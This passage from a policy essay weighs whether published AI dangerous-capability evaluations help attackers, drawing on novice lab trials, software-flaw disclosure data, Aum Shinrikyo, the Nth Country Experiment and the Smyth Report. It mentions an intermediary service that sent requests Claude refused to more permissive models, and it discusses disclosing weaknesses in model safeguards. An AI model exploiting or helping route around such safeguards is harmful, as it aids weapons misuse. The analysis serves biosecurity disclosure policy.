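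Evaluators could check how predictable a finding is by asking specialists to forecast it before they see it. Hong and colleagues did this for their trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the people with only the web and 27% of those with AI models to finish the core tasks, roughly two and five times the actual rates, respectively. The result was new even to experts, though it would have discouraged an attacker more than it helped one. The same method could work for a sensitive finding in a draft report. If most specialists expect the finding, publishing it probably adds little for capable attackers, but if most don't, it would tell even well-informed people something new.

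### Newly discovered software flaws

Cybersecurity evaluations can produce new, usable information much more easily than biological ones. A model that searches a program for weaknesses may find one that nobody has reported. An attacker might still discover it without the write-up by running a similar model on the same program.

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,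 but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation.

These were security audits, but a dangerous capability evaluation could find the same kind of flaw. If its published write-up included working attack code, people with very little skill could use it, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's script kiddie case. The sceptical argument would then fail for beginners as well as for trained groups.

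Software is also unusual because researchers have measured attacks before and after disclosure. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2012) used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average, so some attackers had the information long before publication. After disclosure, however, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The true increase may have been smaller, since early attacks are harder to detect, but this is still strong evidence against assuming that everyone who could use a flaw already knows about it.

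Publication seems to matter less when the information is already public. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* that fixing a previously unpublished flaw caused a spike in attacks, while fixing one already public reduced them. A fix can disclose a flaw because attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed.

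These figures don't transfer directly to biology, where an attacker can't download a finished attack and run it. They are more relevant to weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards, which are also part of a computer system. The Forum recommends keeping the details of such weaknesses private until the developer has fixed them, or for a set period such as 12 months. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra was consistent with this recommendation, since it disclosed the early version's low refusal rate only after OpenAI had supplied a better version.

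Delaying publication of a weakness works well for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can update it for everyone at once. It works less well for an open-weight model, because attackers could still exploit a weakness published after 12 months in copies that people downloaded before the fix.

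## Whether novices could use what a report tells them

A beginner can exploit a published software flaw if somebody else has written the attack code, because a computer then carries out most of the attack. In biology the reader has to do much of the work by hand, so sceptics assume that a novice who learned something new from an evaluation report could not act on it.

The best evidence about what beginners can do in a laboratory is the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran. It tested AI models rather than documents, so applying the results to reports requires further argument.

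### What the novices managed

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or about 156 hours. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post, so nobody could help them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

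| Task | Web only | Web and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main test, in the last row, had a P value of 0.759. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three-quarters of the time.

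The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where the difference between the groups had a P value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task and 63% of the others did, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, and it left out people who dropped out or missed more than a few sessions.

In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

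The range is wide because only nine people finished the core tasks. The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, and it had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its results make a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

People with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful source, and those with AI rated it above every individual model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think less of the models, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

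The nine finishers are evidence that some novices can do this work, especially since five of them had only the web. Luck alone doesn't explain their success. About 26 people assembled the DNA and 23 produced the virus, and if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, only about four people would have done both. Some beginners are evidently much more capable than others, so the average result is a poor guide to what the best few can do.

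They never had to combine the separate steps into one project, however.

### From a tutor to a document

A sceptic could argue that if eight weeks with several AI models added so little in this trial, a report should add even less. Like a tutor, a model answers follow-up questions, looks at photographs of failed experiments and adapts its explanation to the person asking, whereas a report gives every reader the same text.

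This is a reasonable starting point, and its conclusion is probably right for most documents. But it assumes that the tutor would have told the novice everything in the document accurately.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what researchers measured in any AI safety evaluation and what claims this supports. Hong and colleagues measured what models add, not what a document adds. Their trial supports the sceptic's claim only if a document can't help more than a model does, but a document could help more in several ways.

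One difference is that a report can tell novices something they would never have thought to ask a model about, though they still have to realise that it matters. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Forty per cent never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong.

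A document can also be shorter than a model's answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which some participants said that the model's long answers slowed them down. An earlier version of the AI tutor kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. A report written for a different laboratory could cause the same kind of confusion.

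The popularity of YouTube counts against the sceptic's argument, since a video can't answer questions either. People who had both kinds of source seem to have found some fixed ones more useful than the interactive ones. This doesn't show that a written report would be equally useful, because videos demonstrate movements that are hard to describe. The ratings are also opinions, and people can be wrong about what helped them. But the ratings suggest that interactivity alone doesn't make a source better.

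Finally, a document can be a substitute for a model, as Scale AI thinks the supplied paper probably was in the computer-based study.

### Where wrong advice stopped people

The sceptic's argument is weakest where the tutor gave bad advice. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial's AI group, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task. In its design stage, which could be done entirely on a computer, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. Then they had to join the pieces at the bench.

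In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. It looked as though the other 44 knew what to do and failed because they lacked practical skill.

According to the notebooks, many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used or requested an unsuitable combination, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original count.

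The models were partly responsible, because they often recommended the wrong pieces or method. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the web-only group but were no more likely to request the right materials. A short text with the correct plan could have removed this part of the barrier in 2025.

If such a text had given all 60 people a workable plan, and the 31 who hadn't found one on their own had then succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who had, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan on their own may also have been better at the bench. If the other 31 had been only half as likely to succeed, the total would have been about 18.

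The effect on the whole sequence would have been smaller in absolute terms. Four of the 12 people who assembled the DNA completed all three core tasks. If a third of the 25 had done so, the number of finishers would have risen from four to about eight, out of 77 novices.

These figures depend on people who never got the text, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those people would have failed in the lab anyway. The reanalysis also covers only the AI group. People without models were about as successful at the DNA task as the AI group, so it is unclear whether bad advice made the AI group do worse than it otherwise would have or just cancelled out other benefits.

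Even so, the reanalysis is direct evidence against the premise that people who lack information couldn't use it. Some of these novices probably had enough practical skill to succeed but lacked a correct plan. Many had the right materials in front of them and needed somebody to confirm which ones to use.

The benefit of such a text may not last. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Someone with a current model that will answer would therefore gain little from a text correcting the 2025 errors.

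A report could still help where today's models are wrong, and finding those places is part of an evaluator's job.

### How hard the practical skills are to learn

The reanalysis reduces the number of failures that poor technique can explain, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. How much this matters is part of a wider dispute about tacit knowledge.

Many sceptics think that practical skill and facilities are the main barriers to biological weapons, and that better information does little to overcome either. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls skill one of the main barriers for novices. Ho and Berg report that virology experts consider suitable laboratories expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. If the sceptics are right, a document could be new, correct and clear and still make almost no difference.

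Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, disagree, at least about models, and argue that current ones can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who are SecureBio scientists, challenge the importance of skill more directly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence.

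Their time estimates also help identify what a written report might supply. The last column of this table is inferred from the kind of skill involved, not taken from their article.

| Skill | Time to learn | What a report could add |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without | Almost nothing, because people need practice |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Very little, because instructions are already public |
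| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | A little, though the remedies are already in print |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Some help, if the reader's conditions are similar |
| Diagnosing a failure that isn't in the literature | Years | A lot, if it covers the same failure |

Jia and colleagues also distinguish between muscle memory and expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. A report can't pass on muscle memory, but it can pass on an expert's judgement about a difficult problem, and the reader then doesn't need the years of experience behind it. However, an attacker would probably meet many such problems, and one report is unlikely to cover more than a few.

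Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach of ordinary people. They cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures are good evidence that people can learn the skills in a class or a team with access to a laboratory, but weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

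The Active Site trial is a better test because nobody taught the participants, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the web-only group learned to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth. The researchers had expected this to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But only 12% of the group produced the virus. Some of the others may have run out of time, since participants couldn't start on the virus until they had succeeded with the cells.

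Lack of laboratory skill also can't be the whole reason novices rarely finish long projects, since a project with many steps gives people many chances to fail in any subject. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which people attempted complete cyberattacks, which require no laboratory work. Nearly everyone failed at the more difficult attacks, with or without AI, and the models' effect on completing an attack was mostly not statistically significant.

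The need for facilities is a stronger argument for the sceptics, at least for novices. The Active Site trial can't test it, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Ho and Berg note a possible reply, that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities. But most of those people presumably have scientific training, so they aren't novices. A complete beginner would still have to find somewhere to work, and a system card wouldn't help with that.

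The trial led several specialists to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Forecasters also don't expect novices' laboratory success to translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. If they are right, a small improvement in novices' laboratory work would increase the overall risk by even less.

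### What is known about 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which novices use 2026 models in a real laboratory. Righetti would like to see one about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding skilled staff to run such studies. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and companies launched four new leading models while it was in progress. Active Site intends to repeat it, but for now the laboratory evidence is more than a year behind the models.

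The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run laboratory studies but has published few details. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, but doesn't say how many did or how a comparison group performed. People who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in the task of growing cells. The difference could be due to the tasks or the models, or AISI's more determined participants may have asked more questions and also been more likely to succeed anyway.

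AISI reports that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the web (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The contrast with the Active Site results suggests that models help novices much more with planning than with carrying out the plan. If so, much of the help a written report could offer is the kind that models are best at giving.

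The Los Alamos pilot is too small to settle the question, and it used an even older model. Three of the five novices with AI completed the whole procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped people who got stuck.

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from tests of models working without a novice. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of whether models can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, including the ambiguous results that confuse novices. *Biosecurity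 Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can carry out by itself. None of these tests measures whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory.

A novice might also use a report by handing it to an AI agent. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate specialised software from limited public information. When an agent can do this, the reader doesn't need to understand the paper, so "novices couldn't use it" is no longer a good reason to publish a technical detail. This applies only to work on a computer, and someone still has to do the laboratory work.

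### What a novice could take from a report

The scores in a typical system card would not have helped participants in the Active Site trial if they had received one on their first day, because the researchers had already chosen strong models for them. An outline of the evaluators' methods would not have helped either, because it contains less practical information than the goals the participants already had.

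A sentence identifying the right design for the DNA task would have been much more valuable. Even a warning that models often got this step wrong might have led some people to check their plans. Few write-ups are likely to identify a correct design, and doing so would help only a reader working on the same problem. But correct, specific advice is the only part of a report that the evidence from novices gives some reason to worry about.

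Researchers could test this fairly cheaply, because the design stage needs no laboratory. They could give novices the same harmless problem and a current AI model, and have a randomly chosen half also read a short report containing the correct pointer. In 2025, 29 of the 60 people who requested materials (48%) had a workable plan. At that starting rate, about 77 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%, far fewer than a full laboratory trial would need. If nearly everyone with a 2026 model now finds the right plan without the report, the pointer is redundant for that problem, and researchers would need to repeat the test on one that current models still get wrong.

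## Trained groups and state programmes

Sceptics can most easily dismiss the risk from beginners, because most beginners couldn't carry out a biological attack whatever they read. Some people with scientific training could use a new fact, so the sceptical argument has to assume that they would have found it anyway. Lewis and colleagues say that the obstacles to discovering hazardous information may differ from the obstacles to misusing it, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

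### How many attackers there are and how skilled they are

Lewis and colleagues warn about publicising easily discovered facts when there are many unskilled attackers. This may seem surprising, since unskilled people can do so little with what they learn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three expert attackers each have a 95% chance of finding some fact unaided. Publishing it gives it to an average of 0.15 experts who would not otherwise have found it. Now suppose that 1,000 unskilled attackers each have a 60% chance of finding it. About 400 would not find it unaided, and if 2% of those could act on it, publication adds eight capable attackers, more than fifty times as many as in the first case.

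If 1,000 people are looking for the fact, somebody will almost certainly find it. But the other attackers learn it only if the finder shares it, and people planning a crime have good reasons to keep quiet.

Lewis and colleagues also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many others are missing. The most hazardous piece is the hardest to find, and it may be the know-how for a technique rather than an experimental result.

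Arithmetic supports the first point. Suppose an attack involves five independent obstacles and a write-up removes one of them. A group with a 30% chance of overcoming each obstacle has about a 0.2% chance of overcoming all five, which the write-up raises to 0.8%. A group with an 80% chance at each goes from 33% to 41%. The weaker group more than triples its chances, but the stronger group gains about 14 times as many percentage points, so the same write-up is worth most to groups that lack very little else.

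According to Lewis and colleagues, information can also replace other resources, so an attacker who is short of one may gain a lot from information that makes up for it. For example, a group that can't safely consult an expert might get some of the same help from an expert's published comments.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. It had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but every attempt had failed. To find out why, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security.

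The cult had far more money than most trained groups would. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. (Bleek worked on an early stage of the Danzig study, so the two accounts aren't independent.) The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Rosenau also considered the cult's resources impressive and its staff dedicated in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001).

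The cult's first biological project produced a huge volume of liquid that appears to have harmed nobody, even a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. Danzig and colleagues list five possible reasons for the failure, ranging from unsuitable starting material to too little of the finished product, and think that several or all may have contributed. Bleek considers the starting material the most likely problem, but adds that the cult would still have faced many others if it had solved that one.

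The cult didn't make good use of the information it had, though some of these problems could in principle have been due to missing information. Members tested the liquid on mice and saw no toxic effect, though a few of the mice died, which left some doubt. The cult sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. Two leading members recalled that in a later project, the people involved knew their material was a harmless variety and planned to alter it.

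Danzig and colleagues speculate that members of the cult had in mind a technique that other scientists had published a few years earlier. Bleek thinks the technique was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities. If both are right, the cult found a relevant paper without help from a threat assessment but couldn't use it, much as a sceptic would predict.

A lack of practice seems to explain more. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported that Danzig said at the study's launch that working with bacteria requires a "hands-on feel". The head of the programme knew about viruses but had little experience of bacteria. Someone with a doctorate in a neighbouring subject may therefore be close to a novice at the relevant task, and counting science graduates will overstate the size of the trained group.

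The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. One of the people working on the chemical weapons had a master's degree in chemistry, and Danzig thought that an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's two best-known nerve agent attacks killed 20 people in total, although Danzig and colleagues found that it only produced the agent in a laboratory and never got its factory to work. The contrast suggests that written instructions are more useful to a trained chemist than to a trained biologist, so evaluators should probably be more careful about procedural detail in chemistry.

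Danzig and colleagues made a similar judgement about their own publication. After consulting several advisers, they blurred some details and withheld an appendix on how the cult made its nerve agent, though suitable readers could request the appendix. Their study resembles an evaluation write-up in that it explains to defenders what stopped an attacker.

The best argument that a document of that kind could have helped the cult is that the cult worked in secret. A small group of leaders did most of the weapons work themselves, which kept it hidden but severely limited the skills they could draw on. A specialist's published account of why such projects fail would have given them outside advice without the risk of asking for it. Today they could also ask an AI model, so the account would add less than it would have in 1990.

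They would also have had to believe the advice. Global Security Newswire reports that senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. After repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, according to Bleek. A reader that suspicious might ignore correct advice in an official report, or try something else because of it.

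The cult's failures are only limited reassurance about other groups. Danzig and colleagues emphasise its persistence and point out that its successes in chemistry also came after many failures. Even occasional police attention disrupted the work. In 1990, three arrests on an unrelated charge led the cult to dismantle its weapons facilities. A write-up that saves a month is more useful to a group that may have to stop at any moment than to one that can work undisturbed.

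The researchers couldn't interview the head of the biological programme, and prison rules limited other interviews to an hour and banned recording. Most of what we know about the biological work therefore comes from the memories of people who weren't in charge of it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, an American nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing whether a country without secret information could design a nuclear weapon. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes* describes how the laboratory hired three physicists, fresh out of university, to attempt a design using only unclassified sources. After three years they had what the laboratory considered a credible design, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. They later learned that their device,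 if built, would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

This strongly supports the premise that people able to use information would find it themselves. The physicists had no experience with weapons, nobody gave them a reading list, and the subject was one of the most closely guarded in the world.

But this was one team, and it could have succeeded even if such a team had only a 5% chance of success. The physicists also produced only a design, so they never had to obtain the materials or build a weapon. Design is mostly theory and calculation, which people can learn from books more easily than they can learn to keep cells alive.

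The physicists also took three years. Suppose a list of the right sources would have saved them a year. A government prepared to wait would have reached the same design a little sooner, but a small group with enough money for two and a half years of work would have succeeded instead of running out of funds. So the experiment is better evidence that patient, well-funded people do not need pointers than that nobody with a physics degree needs them.

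American officials seem to have thought the list was worth protecting. In 1995 the government released a heavily redacted version of the laboratory's 1967 summary report, and the National Security Archive cites the bibliography of unclassified publications as an example of what was removed. Everything on that list was already public, so officials could only have been protecting the selection. A redaction is weak evidence that the material was dangerous, but this one does show that officials treated a guide to public sources as sensitive.

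### What scientists wanted from an AI model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the source of the news story about blocked scientists, gives some evidence of what trained people look for. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude, the company's AI model, for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and all five projects could also have had legitimate uses.

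In the table, the last column is a judgement about whether an evaluation write-up could have given them the same help.

| Case | What the scientists wanted | Known link to a state | Could a write-up have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a grant application for research on altering a virus, and later with editing the results | Work planned at a military research institute | No |
| 2 | Several weeks of help with planning experiments, analysing data and writing up research on another virus | None described | Mostly no, though an expert's view of which experiments to prioritise might have been relevant |
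| 3 | A complete grant application for research on how a family of viruses evades immunity | State-associated laboratory | No |
| 4 | A catalogue of natural toxins and software for designing new variants | State-supported programme | No, unless it described a new way of setting up such software |
| 5 | Computer redesign of several toxins, and help with progress reports | National research programme | No, with the same exception |

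These scientists mostly wanted the models to do work for them. In the second case, Anthropic estimated that its older models had provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that this had added little. In the third, the model wrote the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. A published document can't analyse somebody's data or draft their application, and people already working in a field are unlikely to need a system card to find its important papers.

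A write-up might have been slightly useful in the first case. The scientists used a service that offered access to several companies' models and sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Published refusal rates could have helped the service's developers choose among those models, but the developers evidently managed without them and had set up their own tests.

These cases do not show that trained people never gain anything from documents. Anthropic could see only people who used its models, so somebody who found everything they needed in a PDF would not appear in its records. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable rather than typical.

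Another part of the same report describes a cell in northern Yemen that is closer to the usual idea of a trained group. It used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to the model within hours to find out what had gone wrong. It then needed help diagnosing that particular failure, which a general document could provide only if it happened to cover the same fault. A list of common faults might still have given the cell something to check.

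One of Anthropic's cybersecurity cases is more awkward for sceptics. In November 2025 the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. By September 2026 it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Anthropic presents no evidence that anyone copied the method from its earlier account. Freely available software now reproduces much of it, and other attackers could easily have had the same idea. Still, the method went from a well-resourced group to individuals in less than a year, so knowing that a state already has a capability is little help in predicting how soon everybody else will have it.

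### How much a state would already know

A published evaluation is most likely to be redundant for states, because they have their own specialists and secret research. They can also use models without a commercial provider's safeguards. Anthropic found that one researcher in China with links to military research institutions was using Claude while also running a separate model on an internal network.

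State scientists with laboratories and government funding still wanted outside help, though. At least four of the five biological cases involved work with some link to a state, and the scientists or their suppliers went to considerable trouble to get access to an American model. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The scientists mainly wanted work done for them, which a write-up can't do.

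States also read public documents to learn about one another. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone in China who claimed to lead a three-person defence intelligence team spent dozens of sessions collecting public information about foreign directed-energy weapons. One of the weapons had become public only days earlier. The team ranked its sources by credibility and produced briefings for restricted circulation.

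A state could read a system card in the same way, to find out what a rival's models can do and which dangers its evaluators are looking for. It could not learn this from its own laboratory work. The information would be useful intelligence, but it would make a successful attack more likely only if the state could use it to get round a defence.

### The Smyth Report

The Smyth Report is the best-known historical test of whether publication can help a state. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American government released this account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the basic science and described the methods the project used to produce material for the bombs, but left out how the bombs worked. The Soviet Union translated it and printed tens of thousands of copies.

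Soviet leaders already had much more detailed information from spies, including a description of the bomb's design from the physicist Klaus Fuchs. For the few people allowed to see that material, most of the facts in the Smyth Report were redundant. But the report could still help them judge whether their spies' information was genuine, because the American government had now publicly confirmed part of it. It also showed which production methods had worked on an industrial scale, which would be useful to a programme deciding where to spend its money.

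The report could also reach people who would never be allowed to read stolen documents. A large weapons project needs thousands of engineers and scientists, and a government that wants to protect its spies can't tell them everything it knows. Similarly, most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work, as Anthropic recounts in discussing how hard intent is to detect. When sceptics say that a state already knows something, this may be true of only a few officials and not of the people in the laboratory.

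A sentence in the first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen effect had nearly prevented the project's large production reactors from operating. The edition that Princeton University Press published a few weeks later left the sentence out. Anyone who compared the two could see that officials regretted including it, and could prepare for the problem before building a reactor. Removing the sentence may have drawn attention to a fact that a busy reader might have missed in the first printing.

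Lewis and colleagues warn that in biology, a late attempt at secrecy can reveal to attackers which approaches experts consider particularly dangerous. AI developers sometimes revise system cards after release, and people keep copies of the old versions, so evaluators who quietly delete a hazardous passage could draw attention to it. Making many other changes at the same time would make the deletion harder to spot, but catching the problem before publication is much better.

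Nobody can say how much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949. Spies' information influenced the project so much that the report's effect is hard to isolate. The case shows that even a well-informed state can use an official publication, but not that the publication changed the outcome.

### States without a programme

The Soviet Union had started its bomb project before the Smyth Report appeared. A state starting from nothing has no secret research to draw on, so it may be more like a large trained group. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether scientists should have published nuclear engineering research in the 1960s. They argue that publication would have made countries like India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, without giving either much of a defence. The United States and the Soviet Union would presumably have learned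 very little from the same papers.

Security specialists seem to worry about weaker states as well. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will increase it within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The survey was about AI models, so it isn't evidence about published evaluations, but it suggests that it is too simple to assume states already have the relevant knowledge.

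Even if every state already knew what a published evaluation contains, that would settle the question only for states. This follows from Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against judging all actors by the most capable. In the sum over types of actor, a zero for states doesn't change the other terms.

Publication could also lead a state to start a weapons programme, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues warned in a 2023 paper. This would mostly increase the number of attempts, not the chance that each one succeeds, so it belongs with the separate question of publicity.

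Public statements about biological weapons have encouraged a state programme at least once. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that they considered such weapons useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. Another system card describing a familiar risk would probably have much less influence, since governments have heard about AI and biological weapons for years. A surprising result, such as an AI model designing something that specialists had thought impossible, would give a government a stronger reason to invest in such weapons.

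### What each kind of reader might gain

The table estimates how much each kind of content would add for a reader who already has the literature and current AI models. "Evidence" means a study or historical case bears on the estimate, although none measured the effect of reading a write-up. "Judgement" means the estimate comes from reasoning alone.

| Content | Novices | Trained groups | State programmes |
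|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and refusal rates | Very little (judgement) | A little help in choosing a model (judgement) | Very little, except as intelligence about a rival (judgement) |
| Outline of the evaluators' methods | Almost nothing (evidence: most novices in the laboratory trial failed with more guidance than this) | Almost nothing (judgement) | Nothing (judgement) |
| How the testers got the best from a model | Very little (judgement) | Some, if the technique is new and works on downloadable models (judgement) | A little (judgement) |
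| Threat scenario or shortlist of approaches | Very little (judgement) | Some time saved, if it is better than a model's own list (judgement) | Very little for an established programme, more for a new one (judgement) |
| The right source or approach for a specific problem | Some, where current models are still wrong (evidence: the reanalysis of the DNA task) | Time saved, with less effect on eventual success (evidence: the Nth Country Experiment) | A little, mainly as confirmation and for staff without access to secrets (evidence: the Smyth Report) |
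| Expert account of why attempts fail | A little, since few would get far enough to need it (judgement) | Possibly a lot, if they can't consult specialists (evidence: Aum Shinrikyo) | Some, if it reveals an unexpected problem (evidence: the deleted sentence in the Smyth Report) |
| Full question set with answers | Very little (judgement) | Some, but less as models improve (evidence: models' scores on the virology test) | Very little (judgement) |
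| Working attack code for an unfixed software flaw | A lot (judgement) | A lot (evidence: attacks rose sharply after disclosure, though the data don't show who carried them out) | Some, if the flaw is new to them (judgement) |

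## Whether small additions can be ignored

Most of what evaluators publish probably adds very little for any kind of reader, but a small addition can still matter if there are many others like it or if the possible harm is very large. Small harms from secrecy can matter for the same reasons, so the fact that small amounts add up does not by itself settle whether to publish.

### One paper or a rule for the whole field

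An evaluator deciding whether to publish a sensitive passage can often truthfully say that another group will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations have found the same sensitive technique, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it. Each organisation then faces an 87% chance that at least one of the other nine will publish, so keeping quiet seems nearly pointless. That reasoning is accurate for each organisation, but if all ten act on it, all ten publish. The technique would stay unpublished if they all followed a rule against publishing it.

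The rule works only if others follow it too, though. An organisation that holds back alone gives up the benefits of publishing, and there is still an 87% chance that the technique comes out anyway. Agreement may be hard to reach across countries. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a new group of evaluators in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). They come from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, and many have had little technical contact with each other. Members may discuss only information that is already public, and must not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or advice on fixing failed experiments. But these rules apply to the group's meetings and materials, not to everything its members publish.

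Shevlane and Dafoe would also not let researchers justify publishing a paper by saying that it adds little to the existing literature. This is less convincing, because no rule that evaluators adopt now can remove a fact that has been in textbooks for thirty years, and withholding it achieves nothing even if everybody complies. Their advice works better for small additions that have not yet been published. Twenty authors could each truthfully say that their paper added little to the previous one, and the twentieth paper could still contain something that none of them would have published all at once.

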